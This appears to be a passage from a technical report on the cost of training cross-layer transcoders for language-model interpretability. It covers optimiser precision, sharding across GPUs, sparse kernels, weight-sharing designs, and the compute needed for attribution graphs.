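| Everything in 32-bit | 16 | 1,070 GB, or 13 GPUs | 6,450 GB, or 81 GPUs |
| 16-bit weights and gradients, 32-bit Adam | 12 | 800 GB, or 10 GPUs | 4,840 GB, or 60 GPUs |
| The same, without momentum | 8 | 530 GB, or 7 GPUs | 3,230 GB, or 40 GPUs |
| 16-bit weights and gradients, 8-bit Adam | 6 | 400 GB, or 5 GPUs | 2,420 GB, or 30 GPUs |

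These counts assume that every GPU's memory is completely full, which isn't possible in practice. For a batch of 8,192 tokens, one 16-bit copy of all 2 million feature values takes 33 GB, and dense training needs several such copies. Draye and colleagues also keep gradients in 32-bit precision, which adds two bytes per parameter. With the usual 32-bit Adam, the CLT for Gemma 2 2B would realistically need two servers with eight GPUs each.

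Smaller batches reduce the memory for feature values but can leave the GPUs underused. Researchers can also discard the largest intermediate results and recompute them one block of features at a time when needed. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire of Goodfire found that this recomputation halved peak memory but made each step take 1.3 to 1.4 times as long on autoencoders with 524,288 and 786,432 features.

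### Dropping momentum and using fewer bits

Fitting a CLT on one server is worth some effort, because connections between servers are usually slower than those inside them. The CLT on Gemma 2 2B would fit on a server with eight H100s, which have 640 GB of memory in total, if its optimiser state were smaller. Either dropping momentum or storing the optimiser's averages in 8 bits would be enough, although dropping momentum would leave only about 110 GB for everything else.

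With momentum set to zero, Adam's first running average is the current gradient, so there is no need to store it. Lindsey and colleagues had some success with this but were still evaluating it. McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 models without momentum, as Lieberum and colleagues had done with the original Gemma Scope autoencoders. Momentum is therefore not essential, though we can't tell from these models how much it might have improved them.

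Lindsey and colleagues found that 16-bit weights work well but that training becomes unstable unless Adam's averages stay in 32-bit precision with stochastic rounding. They also report, however, that 8-bit averages work in some cases. Stochastic rounding rounds a number up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the result is right on average. Small updates that ordinary rounding would always discard then have an effect over many steps.

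chanind-goodfire tested eleven combinations of precision on autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with 32,768 features and 500 million training tokens. On a standard benchmark of 113 classification tasks, 8-bit averages made no detectable difference. The second test used tokens at the start of a sequence, which the autoencoders hadn't seen in training and whose activations are about 14 times as large as usual. The table shows the reconstruction error on these tokens relative to full 32-bit training.

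| Weights | Adam's averages | Relative error on large activations |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 32-bit | 0.99 |
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 1.22 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit integers, stochastic rounding | 2.1 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit integers | 23 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit floating point | 66 |

How safe 8-bit averages look therefore depends heavily on the test. Stochastic rounding removes most of the damage, uses no extra memory and adds about 1.6% to the time per step. The 16-bit results come from single runs, while the 8-bit integer results are averaged over three runs.

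JumpReLU's learned thresholds cause another problem, because their updates can be so small that rounding erases them when the averages are stored in 8 bits. In otherwise identical runs, chanind-goodfire got 17 active features per token with full precision and 70 with 8-bit averages. Stochastic rounding, the remedy for large activations, didn't help here and gave 86. The training loss didn't reveal the problem. Keeping 32-bit averages for the thresholds alone largely fixed it, although this was tested in only one, shorter run. The fix needs almost no extra memory, since a CLT with 2 million features has only 2 million thresholds among its 67 billion parameters.

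These tests used autoencoders on single layers. A CLT adds up contributions from features in many layers, so rounding errors might combine differently. Lower precision also saves memory only if the code applies it throughout. At first, all eleven settings hit the same limit on the number of features because a few small 32-bit quantities were converting the largest array back to 32-bit. Fixing this cut peak memory from 43 to 22 GiB.

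### Splitting a CLT across GPUs

A CLT that is too large for one GPU has to be sharded, so that each GPU holds only some of the weights. In ordinary data parallelism, each GPU has a complete copy of the network and processes different tokens. Every GPU would then need enough memory for the whole CLT, and the GPUs would have to combine all their gradients at each step. For the CLT on Gemma 2 2B, the gradients alone take up 134 GB. McDougall and colleagues therefore split the decoder weights across many devices and used as little data parallelism as they could.

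The CLT is usually divided by feature rather than by layer, because features in each layer write to all the later layers. Each GPU gets a share of the features from every layer, together with their encoders and all their decoders. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, a training step works as follows.

1. Every GPU receives the inputs and the target outputs of all the MLP layers, for the same batch of tokens.
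2. It computes its own features and adds up what they contribute to each layer's output. This gives a partial reconstruction.
3. The GPUs add their partial reconstructions together and each receives the total. This operation is called an all-reduce.
4. Each GPU compares the total with the targets, computes the gradients for its own weights and updates them.

The third step is the only one in which GPUs exchange results. They never exchange gradients, because each weight exists on only one GPU.

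Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT needs L times as much network bandwidth as per-layer transcoders at the same number of FLOPs per GPU. If each GPU holds the same number of weights in both cases, it does the same amount of arithmetic per token. With per-layer transcoders, a GPU can hold features from just one layer, so it sends a partial reconstruction of d numbers per token. A CLT's features write to all L layers, so the GPU has to send L·d numbers per token.

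With the same number of features, a CLT for a 26-layer model also needs about seven times as many GPUs to hold its weights, and each GPU sends 26 times as much data. Total traffic per token is therefore nearly 190 times as high.

Whether this slows training depends on how fast the links between GPUs are. For the Llama CLT and a batch of 8,192 tokens, the reconstruction is 537 MB at two bytes per number. In a common form of all-reduce, each of eight GPUs sends about 940 MB. The arithmetic for the same batch would take a quarter of a second at half the GPUs' peak speed. To keep communication to a tenth of that time, each GPU would have to send about 38 GB per second. The links within an H100 server are much faster than that, but those between servers may not be. Lindsey and colleagues warn that slow links between servers can severely reduce training speed once a CLT no longer fits on one server.

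### Sharding the decoder by output dimension

Another arrangement removes the all-reduce. It still divides the encoder by feature, but gives each GPU a slice of every decoder vector. With eight GPUs and a width of 2,048, the first GPU would hold the first 256 entries of each vector, the second the next 256, and so on. Each GPU can then fully reconstruct its own slice of the MLP outputs and compute the error on it without summing partial reconstructions across GPUs.

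Each GPU needs to know which features are active anywhere in the CLT, and how strongly. The GPUs therefore exchange the positions and values of the active features, then exchange the corresponding gradients during the backward pass. The largest Haiku CLT has 235 active features per token, summed over layers. At about six bytes each, they take 1.4 KB per token to send. The full reconstruction for Llama 3.2 1B takes 66 KB per token. Ameisen and colleagues describe this method but hadn't implemented it.

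The saving depends on sparsity, which may be low at the start of training. In Draye and colleagues' GPT-2 run, the average number of active features fell by a factor of about 1,000 as the sparsity penalty increased. The TopK activation function avoids this problem by keeping only the K largest features for each token from the first step.

EleutherAI uses this approach in clt-training. The original model is small enough to fit on each GPU, so each GPU first runs it on different text. The GPUs then share the resulting activations so that they all have the same tokens, and each computes its own part of the encoder. They pool their active features, select the K largest and compute their slices of the output. Sharing the original activations still takes a lot of time because they are dense vectors. Lindsey and colleagues suggest overlapping most of this transfer with computation, by running the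 encoder on one part of the data while the next part is being sent, but they knew of no public implementation.

They measured a combined forward and backward pass on four A40s, an older Nvidia GPU, with 524,288 features, 64 of them active per token, and a batch of 65,536 tokens. Utilisation here means the share of the GPUs' peak speed used for necessary operations, which exclude multiplications by inactive decoder vectors.

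| Setup | Utilisation |
|---|---|
| Decoder divided by output dimension, TopK | 47.8% |
| The same, with faster code for finding the K largest | 53.8% |
| Decoder divided by feature | 40% |
| Groupmax instead of TopK | 65.3% |

Dividing the decoder by output dimension makes training roughly 1.2 to 1.35 times as fast as dividing it by feature, depending on the TopK code used for comparison. The advantage should be larger when the GPUs are in different servers, but this test used only one server. The choice of activation function affects training speed about as much. Groupmax divides the features into groups and keeps the largest in each, so the GPUs don't have to search through all the features.

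A variant of TopK selects the same number of features from each GPU instead of the K largest overall. Every GPU then has the same amount of data to send, but features on different GPUs no longer compete for a place among the K largest, which slightly changes what the CLT can learn. Lindsey and colleagues were unsure whether this effect was big enough to matter. They still let the number of active features vary by layer, because they had found that it tends to rise with depth and then drop sharply in the last few layers.

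### Measured training runs

In March 2026, Draye and colleagues published timings for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, both run on one server with eight H100s. The last two rows of the table show the results of applying the formula for dense training to their settings.

| | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 16 |
| Features per layer | 24,576 | 65,536 |
| CLT parameters | 1.7 billion | 20.4 billion |
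| Training tokens | 209 million | 307 million |
| Precision | 32-bit | 16-bit |
| Training time | 5 h 4 min | 17 h 35 min |
| H100-hours used | 41 | 141 |
| FLOPs from the formula | $2.1\times10^{18}$ | $3.8\times10^{19}$ |
| H100-hours at half of peak 16-bit speed | 1.2 | 21 |

At 2.95 dollars an hour, the GPT-2 run would cost about 120 dollars and the Llama run about 415 dollars, not including the cost of recording the activations.

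The paper's count of 27.4 billion parameters for a Llama CLT assumes an expansion factor of 48. The timed run used a factor of 32, which the library's documentation recommends for this model on eight H100s. If the run had used a factor of 48, the ideal time would be 31 H100-hours, and the actual time would be 4.5 times the ideal instead of 6.7 times.

A gap of 6.7 means the GPUs did useful arithmetic at about 7.5% of their peak speed. If the run skipped inactive features in the decoder, it did fewer operations than the formula counts, and the true percentage is lower. Simpler networks can run at about half of peak speed. Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8% with an autoencoder of 131,000 features on eight of Google's TPU chips.

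Communication between the GPUs probably explains little of the gap. A step of 8,192 tokens took about 1.7 seconds on average, and GPUs within one server can easily send 940 MB in that time.

Loading the data is a more plausible cause. The run processed 4,850 tokens per second, which is 0.64 GB of uncompressed activations per second. One process could read that easily, but with sharding by feature, every GPU needs all the activations. If each of the eight GPUs loaded its own copy, the server would have to read and decompress over 5 GB per second. Splitting the batch into small pieces could also have slowed the run. The documentation recommends processing 1,024 tokens at a time for this model, an eighth of the full batch, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that very small pieces lower utilisation. The total training time isn't enough to distinguish these causes, and it also includes overheads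 such as start-up and logging.

The GPT-2 run took about 34 times its ideal time, a much larger gap. Much of the difference may come from precision, since an H100 does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at roughly a fifteenth of its peak 16-bit speed. Small CLTs also do less arithmetic for each byte of activations they load, so the GPUs are more likely to sit idle waiting for data. The Llama CLT requires 12 times as many operations per token as the GPT-2 CLT but took only 2.4 times as long per token.

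If training on Gemma 2 ran as far below the ideal speed as the Llama run did, the smaller CLT would take about 1,400 H100-hours and cost $4,200, and the larger one would take 26,000 H100-hours and cost $76,000. Both CLTs do more arithmetic per byte than the Llama one, which should bring them closer to the ideal speed. But the larger CLT would need dozens of GPUs spread over several servers, and its all-reduce would have to use the slower links between them.

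## Methods that make training cheaper

Training a CLT with ordinary dense code uses nearly all the arithmetic on inactive features. Skipping those features saves the most FLOPs but doesn't make the CLT smaller. Other methods give the CLT fewer weights or start from an already trained transcoder.

### Skipping the inactive features

At the end of training, Draye and colleagues' Llama CLT had a mean L0 of 22.5, probably per layer. If so, about 360 of its 1.05 million features were active, and 99.97% of the multiplications in a dense decoder would be by zero.

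A sparse kernel is GPU code that computes only with the active features. Ameisen and colleagues note that it could be used for the decoder's forward pass and for the backward passes of both the decoder and the encoder. The encoder's forward pass has to stay dense, because a feature's activation must be computed to know whether the feature is active. The table shows the resulting FLOPs per token for the Llama CLT.

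| Step | Dense code | With sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, forward | 4.3 billion | 4.3 billion |
| Encoder, backward | 4.3 billion | 1.5 million |
| Decoder, forward | 36.5 billion | 12.5 million |
| Decoder, backward | 73 billion | 25 million |
| Total | 118 billion | 4.3 billion |

The encoder's forward pass rises from 4% of the arithmetic to 99%. Running Llama to produce the activations takes over 2 billion FLOPs per token, which adds about 2% to 118 billion but about 50% to 4.3 billion.

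Ameisen and colleagues estimate that sparse kernels could reduce a CLT's FLOPs by a factor of up to half the number of layers. This follows from counting vectors. On average, a feature has one encoder vector and (L+1)/2 decoder vectors. If the decoder's share of the work becomes negligible, the total falls by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{L+1}{2} = \frac{L+3}{2} \approx \frac{L}{2}$$

For Llama's 16 layers, that is 9.5. The table shows a larger saving, about 27. Making the encoder's backward pass sparse halves the encoder's work. Even in dense code, an encoder weight takes only four FLOPs per token, compared with six for a decoder weight.

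With a fixed number of features per layer, the dense decoder's compute grows quadratically with depth, while the encoder's grows linearly. Google DeepMind used sparse kernels for Gemma Scope 2 and reports that effective FLOPs grew roughly linearly with the number of layers. At that rate, going from 16 layers to 32 roughly doubles the FLOPs per token, compared with a 3.7-fold increase for a dense decoder. The parameter count still grows quadratically, so sparse kernels don't reduce the memory needed for weights and optimiser state.

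### Why the saving in time is smaller

A GPU must fetch numbers from its memory before computing with them. In a dense multiplication, it can fetch a block of decoder vectors once and use it for many tokens. A sparse kernel fetches the vectors of the active features separately for every token and does only one multiplication and one addition with each number it fetches, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

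Lindsey and colleagues timed several kernels on about a million tokens, with 524,288 features, 128 randomly chosen active features per token and a width of 2,048.

| Implementation | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch sparse matrices, COO format | 8.35 s | – |
| PyTorch embedding_bag | 1.87 s | – |
| PyTorch sparse matrices, CSR format | 0.87 s | 1.96 s |
| OpenAI's kernel | 0.84 s | 3.62 s |
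| Meta's xformers kernel | 0.84 s | 1.81 s |

In the forward pass, the OpenAI and Meta kernels reached about 95% of the speed that memory bandwidth allows, which leaves little room for faster code. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 doubled the speed, as expected when fetching data is the bottleneck. Lindsey and colleagues recommend PyTorch's CSR format for most purposes, since it is nearly as fast as Meta's kernel and better handles a varying number of active features per token.

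The sparse kernel does 4,096 times less arithmetic than a dense multiplication of the same size, but these timings suggest it is only roughly 36 times as fast. At 16 bits per number, the forward pass fetches 550 GB. Fetching that much in 0.84 seconds would use about 94% of the memory bandwidth of an Nvidia A40, so the test probably ran on that GPU. At half its peak speed, an A40 would take about 30 seconds to do the dense multiplication.

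Under the same assumptions, a 16-layer CLT with this many features in each layer would train about 15 times as fast as with dense code, compared with 27 times estimated from FLOPs alone. The encoder's forward pass would take a little over half the time, and fetching decoder vectors would take most of the rest.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that faster arithmetic also makes GPUs more likely to have to wait for each other's results. If the arithmetic for the Llama CLT became 15 times as fast, each of eight GPUs would have to send about 570 GB per second to keep communication to a tenth of the computing time, but an H100 can send only about 450 GB per second to the other GPUs in its server. Sparse kernels therefore work best when the GPUs exchange only active features.

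Sparse code is slower than dense code when too many features are active. Under the assumptions above, the decoder's forward pass would stop being faster with sparse code once about one feature in 110 was active, or roughly 600 per layer for the Llama CLT.

The Llama run ended far below that point. But L0 is much higher early in training, so sparse kernels may not help until the sparsity penalty has lowered it. Draye and colleagues don't use them, because their library, CLT-Forge, doesn't force activations to be sparse.

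### Gradients for inactive features

JumpReLU makes sparse kernels harder to use. Its output jumps at the threshold, so the ordinary gradient can't be used to learn the threshold. Researchers use a substitute gradient, called a straight-through estimator, which is also nonzero for some inactive features. A kernel that handles only active features would omit these gradients.

Ameisen and colleagues thought it plausible that this wouldn't matter, or that they could switch to another activation function, but they hadn't tried either. Google DeepMind has since used sparse kernels for a suite of mainly JumpReLU models, which suggests the problem is manageable.

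Dead features, which never activate, get no gradient from the reconstruction error, so they can't recover by themselves. Draye and colleagues add a penalty that pushes inactive features towards activating. This penalty needs a gradient for nearly every feature, so the encoder's backward pass has to be dense again. For the Llama CLT, that would reduce the saving in FLOPs from a factor of 27 to about 14. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that such a penalty can keep useless features alive.

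TopK has no learned threshold and fixes the number of active features in advance, which suits sparse kernels. But it tends to produce many dead features, and finding the K largest activations takes time. An approximate search can be faster, and Lindsey and colleagues got good results with searches set to find only 70% to 95% of the K largest.

### Sharing decoder weights

Reducing memory requires a smaller decoder. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that CLT decoders are highly redundant, and they tested two ways of sharing weights on GPT-2. The table shows both methods and two untested proposals applied to the Llama CLT, with dense code and all 1.05 million features.

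| Design | Parameters | FLOPs per token | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLT | 20.4 billion | 118 billion | Baseline |
| Incremental CLT | 4.3 billion | 21 billion | Similar to a PLT with as many parameters |
| One decoder vector per feature | 4.3 billion | 118 billion | No better than incremental |
| Shared layer-to-layer maps | 4.8 billion | 25 billion | Unknown |
| Each feature writes to at most four layers | 9.9 billion | 55 billion | Unknown |

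An incremental CLT has only one decoder matrix for each target layer, and features from all earlier layers share it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} a^{\ell'}$$

Features with the same number in different layers share a decoder vector for each MLP output. For example, feature 7 in layers 1, 2 and 3 writes the same vector to the third MLP output. The code keeps a running total of these features' activations and decodes it once per layer. This takes as many parameters and FLOPs as a PLT with the same number of features, but more memory for activations, because the code can't finish the backward pass for one layer and free its memory before starting the next.

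Adding a skip connection made incremental CLTs perform about as well as standard CLTs with the same number of parameters. Lindsey and colleagues were still investigating this result. But the change doesn't reduce the compute needed for training. In a 12-layer model like GPT-2, an incremental CLT needs 3.75 times as many features as a standard CLT to reach the same number of parameters. With sparse kernels, it would take more compute to train than the standard CLT, because every extra feature adds to the encoder's forward pass.

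The other variant gives each feature a single decoder vector for all target layers. Lindsey and colleagues had to add learned offsets and scaling factors for each target layer to make this work well. The feature can then write more strongly to one layer than another, but always in the same direction. Sharing the vector saves memory but no FLOPs, because the activations are adjusted differently for each target layer and the code has to decode them separately. This variant did no better than the incremental version on either reconstruction error or replacement score.

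Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more flexible arrangement. Each feature would have one decoder vector of its own, and a matrix shared by all features would convert it for each later layer:

$$W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} = M^{\ell' \to \ell}\,W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

Llama's 16 layers would need 120 of these matrices, totaling about 500 million weights. A feature could then write in different directions at different layers, but all features from the same layer would have to change direction by the same rule. If models amplify most information in similar ways, this constraint may lose little.

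### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a linear map from a transcoder's input directly to its output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b$$

The skip connection can respond to every direction in the transcoder's input, whereas the rest of the transcoder can respond to only a few at a time because few features are active. The features can therefore represent the nonlinear part of the computation. The skip connection also adds little compute. For Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections in all 16 layers would have 67 million weights, or 0.3% as many as the CLT.

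Skip connections could also give a PLT some of the benefits of a CLT. A feature writes to the residual stream, and the skip connections in later layers read that stream and pass on a transformed copy. The feature therefore affects later MLP outputs without decoders for them. These transformations are the same for every feature, so skip PLTs are a partial test of shared layer-to-layer maps.

On GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues found that skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same sparsity, but generally worse replacement scores, except when very few features were active. They think that the skip connections also pass on errors from earlier layers. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, skip PLTs had some advantage over ordinary PLTs, but a smaller one than CLTs had. Shared maps that applied only to features would not pass on those errors, so these results don't rule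 them out.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 reports more positive results for skip connections, which improved reconstruction at a given sparsity for both transcoders and CLTs. On an acronym prompt, graphs made with skip connections also needed fewer features to account for a given share of the influence on the output.

The results may disagree because they use different measures. A skip connection can reduce the number of features in a graph by carrying information that would otherwise need features, but it lowers the replacement score if some of what it carries is error. The second result from Google DeepMind also comes from a single prompt, so it is weaker evidence than the replacement scores.

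### Limiting connections

Lindsey and colleagues list several untested ways to remove cross-layer decoders. A CLT could have them only for features in certain layers or for a random subset of features, or it could let each feature write to only a limited number of later layers. The last option helps most in deep models. In a 100-layer model, letting features write to at most ten layers would remove about 80% of the CLT's parameters.

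It isn't clear how much this would reduce quality. One possible guide is the share of each feature's decoder norm that goes to later layers, which *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measures for two public CLTs. But norms can be misleading. *fmxcoders* (2026) studies crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained on the activations of several layers at once. It finds that only one or two layers effectively drive each feature's activation, even though the decoder norms are spread evenly over the layers. A CLT feature reads from one layer by design, so the finding doesn't directly apply to CLTs. A better test would be to remove distant decoders from a trained CLT and measure how much its replacement score falls.

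Some researchers have trained on fewer layers. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a CLT for just two neighbouring layers of a chess model, partly because compute was limited and partly because those layers seemed the most interpretable. The CLT had a reconstruction error of 1.6%. For its larger Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind trained crosscoders on four layers spread through the model instead of full CLTs. Training on fewer layers takes much less compute, but a graph can't show features for the layers left out.

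Low-rank decoders keep all the connections but use fewer parameters. For example, each feature could have two vectors and write a different mixture of them to each layer, which would reduce the Llama CLT from 20.4 billion parameters to about 6.4 billion. *fmxcoders* applies a related idea to both the encoders and decoders of crosscoders, replacing each large array of weights with a product of smaller ones that cover features, layers and width. A standard crosscoder learns separate weights for every layer, so it must learn a feature that persists across layers again at each one. Factorising the weights encourages it to reuse what the layers have in common. This is encouraging for CLTs, although they are trained for a different task, predicting MLP outputs from MLP inputs.

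Sparsely connected CLTs limit the connections between features instead of the number of decoders. Each feature depends on a small, learned set of earlier features, which should make graphs easier to read. Training takes more compute, though, because each step needs one forward pass with all the connections and another with only the selected ones. The simplest version also needs more memory because it stores a number for every possible connection. For the Llama CLT, that would be about 515 billion numbers, 25 times as many as the CLT has parameters. Keeping only about a thousand likely connections per feature would reduce the memory. In experiments on Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model, reconstruction improved as features were allowed more connections, but many features died.

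With sparse kernels, most of the remaining arithmetic depends on the number of features, so a design that needs fewer features could save more compute. An update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability research site, proposes replacing MLP layers with a sparse mixture of linear transforms. Transcoders tend to represent addition as a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of inputs, and representing everything a model does this way might take an astronomical number of features. One linear transform could cover many related inputs. The work is preliminary, and each transform has more weights than a feature, so the total saving is uncertain.

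### Starting from single-layer models

Single-layer models are easier to train than CLTs because each one fits on fewer GPUs and they can all train in parallel. Google DeepMind therefore built the starting weights of its CLTs and crosscoders from single-layer models it had already trained.

Simply joining the single-layer models together gave too many duplicates, since models for different layers had often learned the same concept. The team's solution was to go through the layers in order:

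1. Take the first group of features from the earliest layer's model. The training method, called Matryoshka training, encourages the first features to be useful on their own, so they are a natural choice.
2. For each chosen feature, find the most similar features in later layers. The measure of similarity is the dot product of the early feature's decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector, which is high when the early feature's output would activate the later one.
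3. Mark those later features as taken, and skip them when choosing from their layers.

The combined model at first has more active features than the team wants, so training starts with a high L0 target, based on the sum of the single-layer values. The target is then lowered over 50,000 steps, or about 205 million tokens at the suite's batch size of 4,096.

Initialising a cross-layer model from single-layer features saves training time but not memory, and each step takes as many FLOPs as before. Google DeepMind reports that one crosscoder's decoder vectors were still fairly similar to their starting values at the end of training. The single-layer features may have been a good approximation from the start, or training may not have changed the vectors enough to find better cross-layer features. Comparing the crosscoder with a randomly initialised one of the same size would help to separate these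 explanations.

The single-layer models were also part of the release, so using them added little compute. A group that wants only a CLT would have to train them first. With dense code, a set of PLTs for a 16-layer model takes less than a fifth as many FLOPs per token as a CLT with the same number of features, so the approach could still reduce total compute if it saves more in CLT training than the PLTs take to train.

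Researchers can also reuse features from a different model. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* reports that initializing a larger model's sparse autoencoder from a smaller model's can reduce the compute needed to train it by 50%. Doing this with a CLT would be harder, because models with different numbers of layers need different sets of decoders.

### Adapting a transcoder to a changed model

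Developers often fine-tune a model after pretraining, for example to make it follow instructions. A transcoder trained on the original model then no longer fits exactly, but much of it should still be useful. Google DeepMind fine-tuned all its existing Gemma Scope 2 models on chat data to make versions for the instruction-tuned Gemma models. These versions converged faster than they would have if trained from scratch, and researchers can compare their features directly with those of the originals.

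Ordinary fine-tuning still needs gradients and optimiser state for every weight. CLT-Forge also supports low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the CLT and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. At rank 16, the Llama CLT would have about 164 million trainable weights instead of 20.4 billion. Memory for the weights, gradients and optimiser would fall from about 245 GB to 43 GB, which fits on one H100. FLOPs would fall by only about a third, because the forward pass and much of the backward pass remain. Draye and colleagues intend this method for adapting public CLTs to smaller datasets. A low-rank correction can adjust existing features, but it has much less capacity to learn many new ones.

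Fine-tuning towards a different objective hasn't worked as well. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a skip PLT for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's output probabilities closer to the original's. The divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

A third option is to learn only what fine-tuning changed in a model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* keeps the base model's MLP layers and adds a small transcoder beside each one to imitate that change. These adapters need only 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders (probably per layer in both cases).

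In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, replacing the MLP layers with the base model's, without adapters, changed the most likely next token 28.5% of the time. The sparsest adapter reduced this to 13.6% and the densest to 9.2%. Fine-tuning the MLP layers directly on the same data gave 8.5%, so the adapters lost little accuracy by being sparse. However, they leave the base model's MLP layers unexplained. The researchers found about 5,600 adapter features involved in writing hesitation words such as "wait", but much of the behaviour depended on computation in the base model.

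## Computing the attribution graph for one prompt

Computing a full attribution graph takes one backward pass through the original model for each feature that is active on the prompt. A longer prompt has more active features, and each pass takes more compute, so the total compute grows with the square of the prompt's length.

### The algorithm

Ameisen and colleagues build a graph one target at a time. A target is any node that receives edges, either a feature or an output.

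1. Run the original model once on the prompt and record its residual stream, MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators.
2. Apply the CLT's encoders to the recorded residual stream to find out which features are active at each token position, and how strongly. Subtract the CLT's reconstruction from each MLP output to get the error nodes.
3. Choose the outputs to explain. The open library circuit-tracer takes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability.
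4. For each target, start with its encoder vector at the layer and position where the target reads the residual stream, and run backwards from there. Treat the MLP outputs, attention patterns and denominators as constants. This gives one vector for every earlier layer and position, which measures how much the target would change if something else were added there.
5. Take the dot product of these vectors with whatever each source added to the residual stream. For a feature, that is its decoder vectors times its activation. For an error node, it is the part of the MLP output that the CLT missed.

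Mistakes in the second step can distort a whole graph. Until January 2026, circuit-tracer ignored skip connections when it calculated the errors. According to Decode Research's *Releases*, the library's change log, this inflated the error nodes in graphs built with skip-connection transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3.

Some earlier methods switched off each active feature in turn and ran the model again to see what changed. Hanna and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of compute even for small models, and that faster, gradient-based methods give less accurate estimates. The local replacement model avoids this loss of accuracy because its gradients give exact direct effects.

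Working backwards also lets researchers stop early. Each pass computes all the edges into one target, so they can start at the output and follow the strongest edges. If they started from the sources, they wouldn't know which ones mattered until they had run the passes.

### The edge formula

Written out for a CLT, the direct effect $a_s\,w_{s \to t}$ of a source feature s on a target feature t is

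$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{(c_s,\ell)\to(c_t,\ell_t)}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $c_s$ are the layer and token position of the source, and $\ell_t$ and $c_t$ are those of the target.

- $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt.
- $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the decoder vector that the source uses to write to the MLP output at layer $\ell$.
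- $J$ is a d-by-d matrix, called a Jacobian, that links the residual stream at the source's position after layer $\ell$ to the residual stream that the target reads. It covers only attention heads and the residual stream itself, since the MLP outputs are constants.
- $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$ is the target's encoder vector, the direction in the residual stream that makes the target fire.
- The sum runs over all the layers where the source writes before the target reads.

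Suppose that the source feature is in layer two with an activation of 3, and the target feature is in layer five. The source writes to the MLP outputs of layers two, three and four before the target reads. If the three terms of the sum are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.05, the weight is 0.45 and the edge is 3 × 0.45 = 1.35. With a per-layer transcoder, only the first term would exist.

The Jacobian sums the contributions of every route from the source's position to the target's. At each layer, a route can stay in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or go through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's attention weight and a fixed matrix. If a model has eight heads per layer, two features at the same token with ten attention layers between them have about 3.5 billion routes connecting them, not counting routes that pass through other tokens.

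The backward pass starts with the target's encoder vector and computes one vector per position at each layer in turn. Each vector combines all the routes from that position and layer to the target, so the pass doesn't list these routes or build the matrix J.

### How compute grows with prompt length

Let P now be the number of parameters in the original model and n the number of tokens in the prompt, with L0 summed over layers. A backward pass that computes gradients for activations but not for weights takes about two FLOPs per parameter per token, or 2·P·n in total. The prompt has L0·n active features, and each one needs its own pass. A full graph therefore takes at most about

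$$C \approx 2\,P\,n \times L0\,n = 2\,P\,L0\,n^2$$

The table applies this formula to a model with 2 billion parameters, roughly the size of Gemma 2 2B without its token embeddings, and an L0 of 100. Gemma 2 2B accepts only 8,192 tokens, so the longest prompt in the table would need a similar model with a longer context. All the figures are calculated, not measured.

| | 20 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
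|---|---|---|---|
| Active features | 2,000 | 200,000 | 10 million |
| FLOPs for a full graph | $1.6\times10^{14}$ | $1.6\times10^{18}$ | $4\times10^{21}$ |
| Time on one H100 at half of peak speed | 0.3 seconds | 53 minutes | 2,200 hours |
| Size of the edge matrix, at four bytes per edge | 0.016 GB | 160 GB | 400,000 GB |

At a rental price of 2.95 dollars an hour, the graph for 100,000 tokens would cost about 6,600 dollars.

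Setting the formula equal to the $3.8\times10^{20}$ FLOPs estimated for training the Gemma 2 2B CLT gives the prompt length at which one full graph costs as much as the training run:

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{3.8\times10^{20}}{2 \times (2\times10^{9}) \times 100}} \approx 31{,}000$$

For 20-token prompts, the same compute would be enough for about 2.4 million graphs. Anyone who studies short prompts will therefore use far more compute up front on the CLT than on the graphs, while anyone who studies long documents may use more on the graphs.

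The steps other than the backward passes add little compute. Finding the active features of a CLT with 2.5 million features takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model, but it happens only once per prompt. The dot products with the decoder vectors add about 0.2% to each backward pass. Ameisen and colleagues likewise report that the backward passes take most of the compute.

### Why these are upper bounds

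Efficient code can do much less arithmetic than the formula implies. The backward pass skips the MLP layers, which hold most of a model's parameters. It also skips the parts of attention that determine the attention patterns. In a standard transformer, only $2d^2$ of the $12d^2$ weights in each layer remain, so the work falls to about a sixth.

The pass for each target also needs to cover only the layers below it and the tokens up to its position. If features are spread evenly over layers and positions, each of these limits halves the work again. Together, the savings could reduce the total to about a twenty-fourth of the bound.

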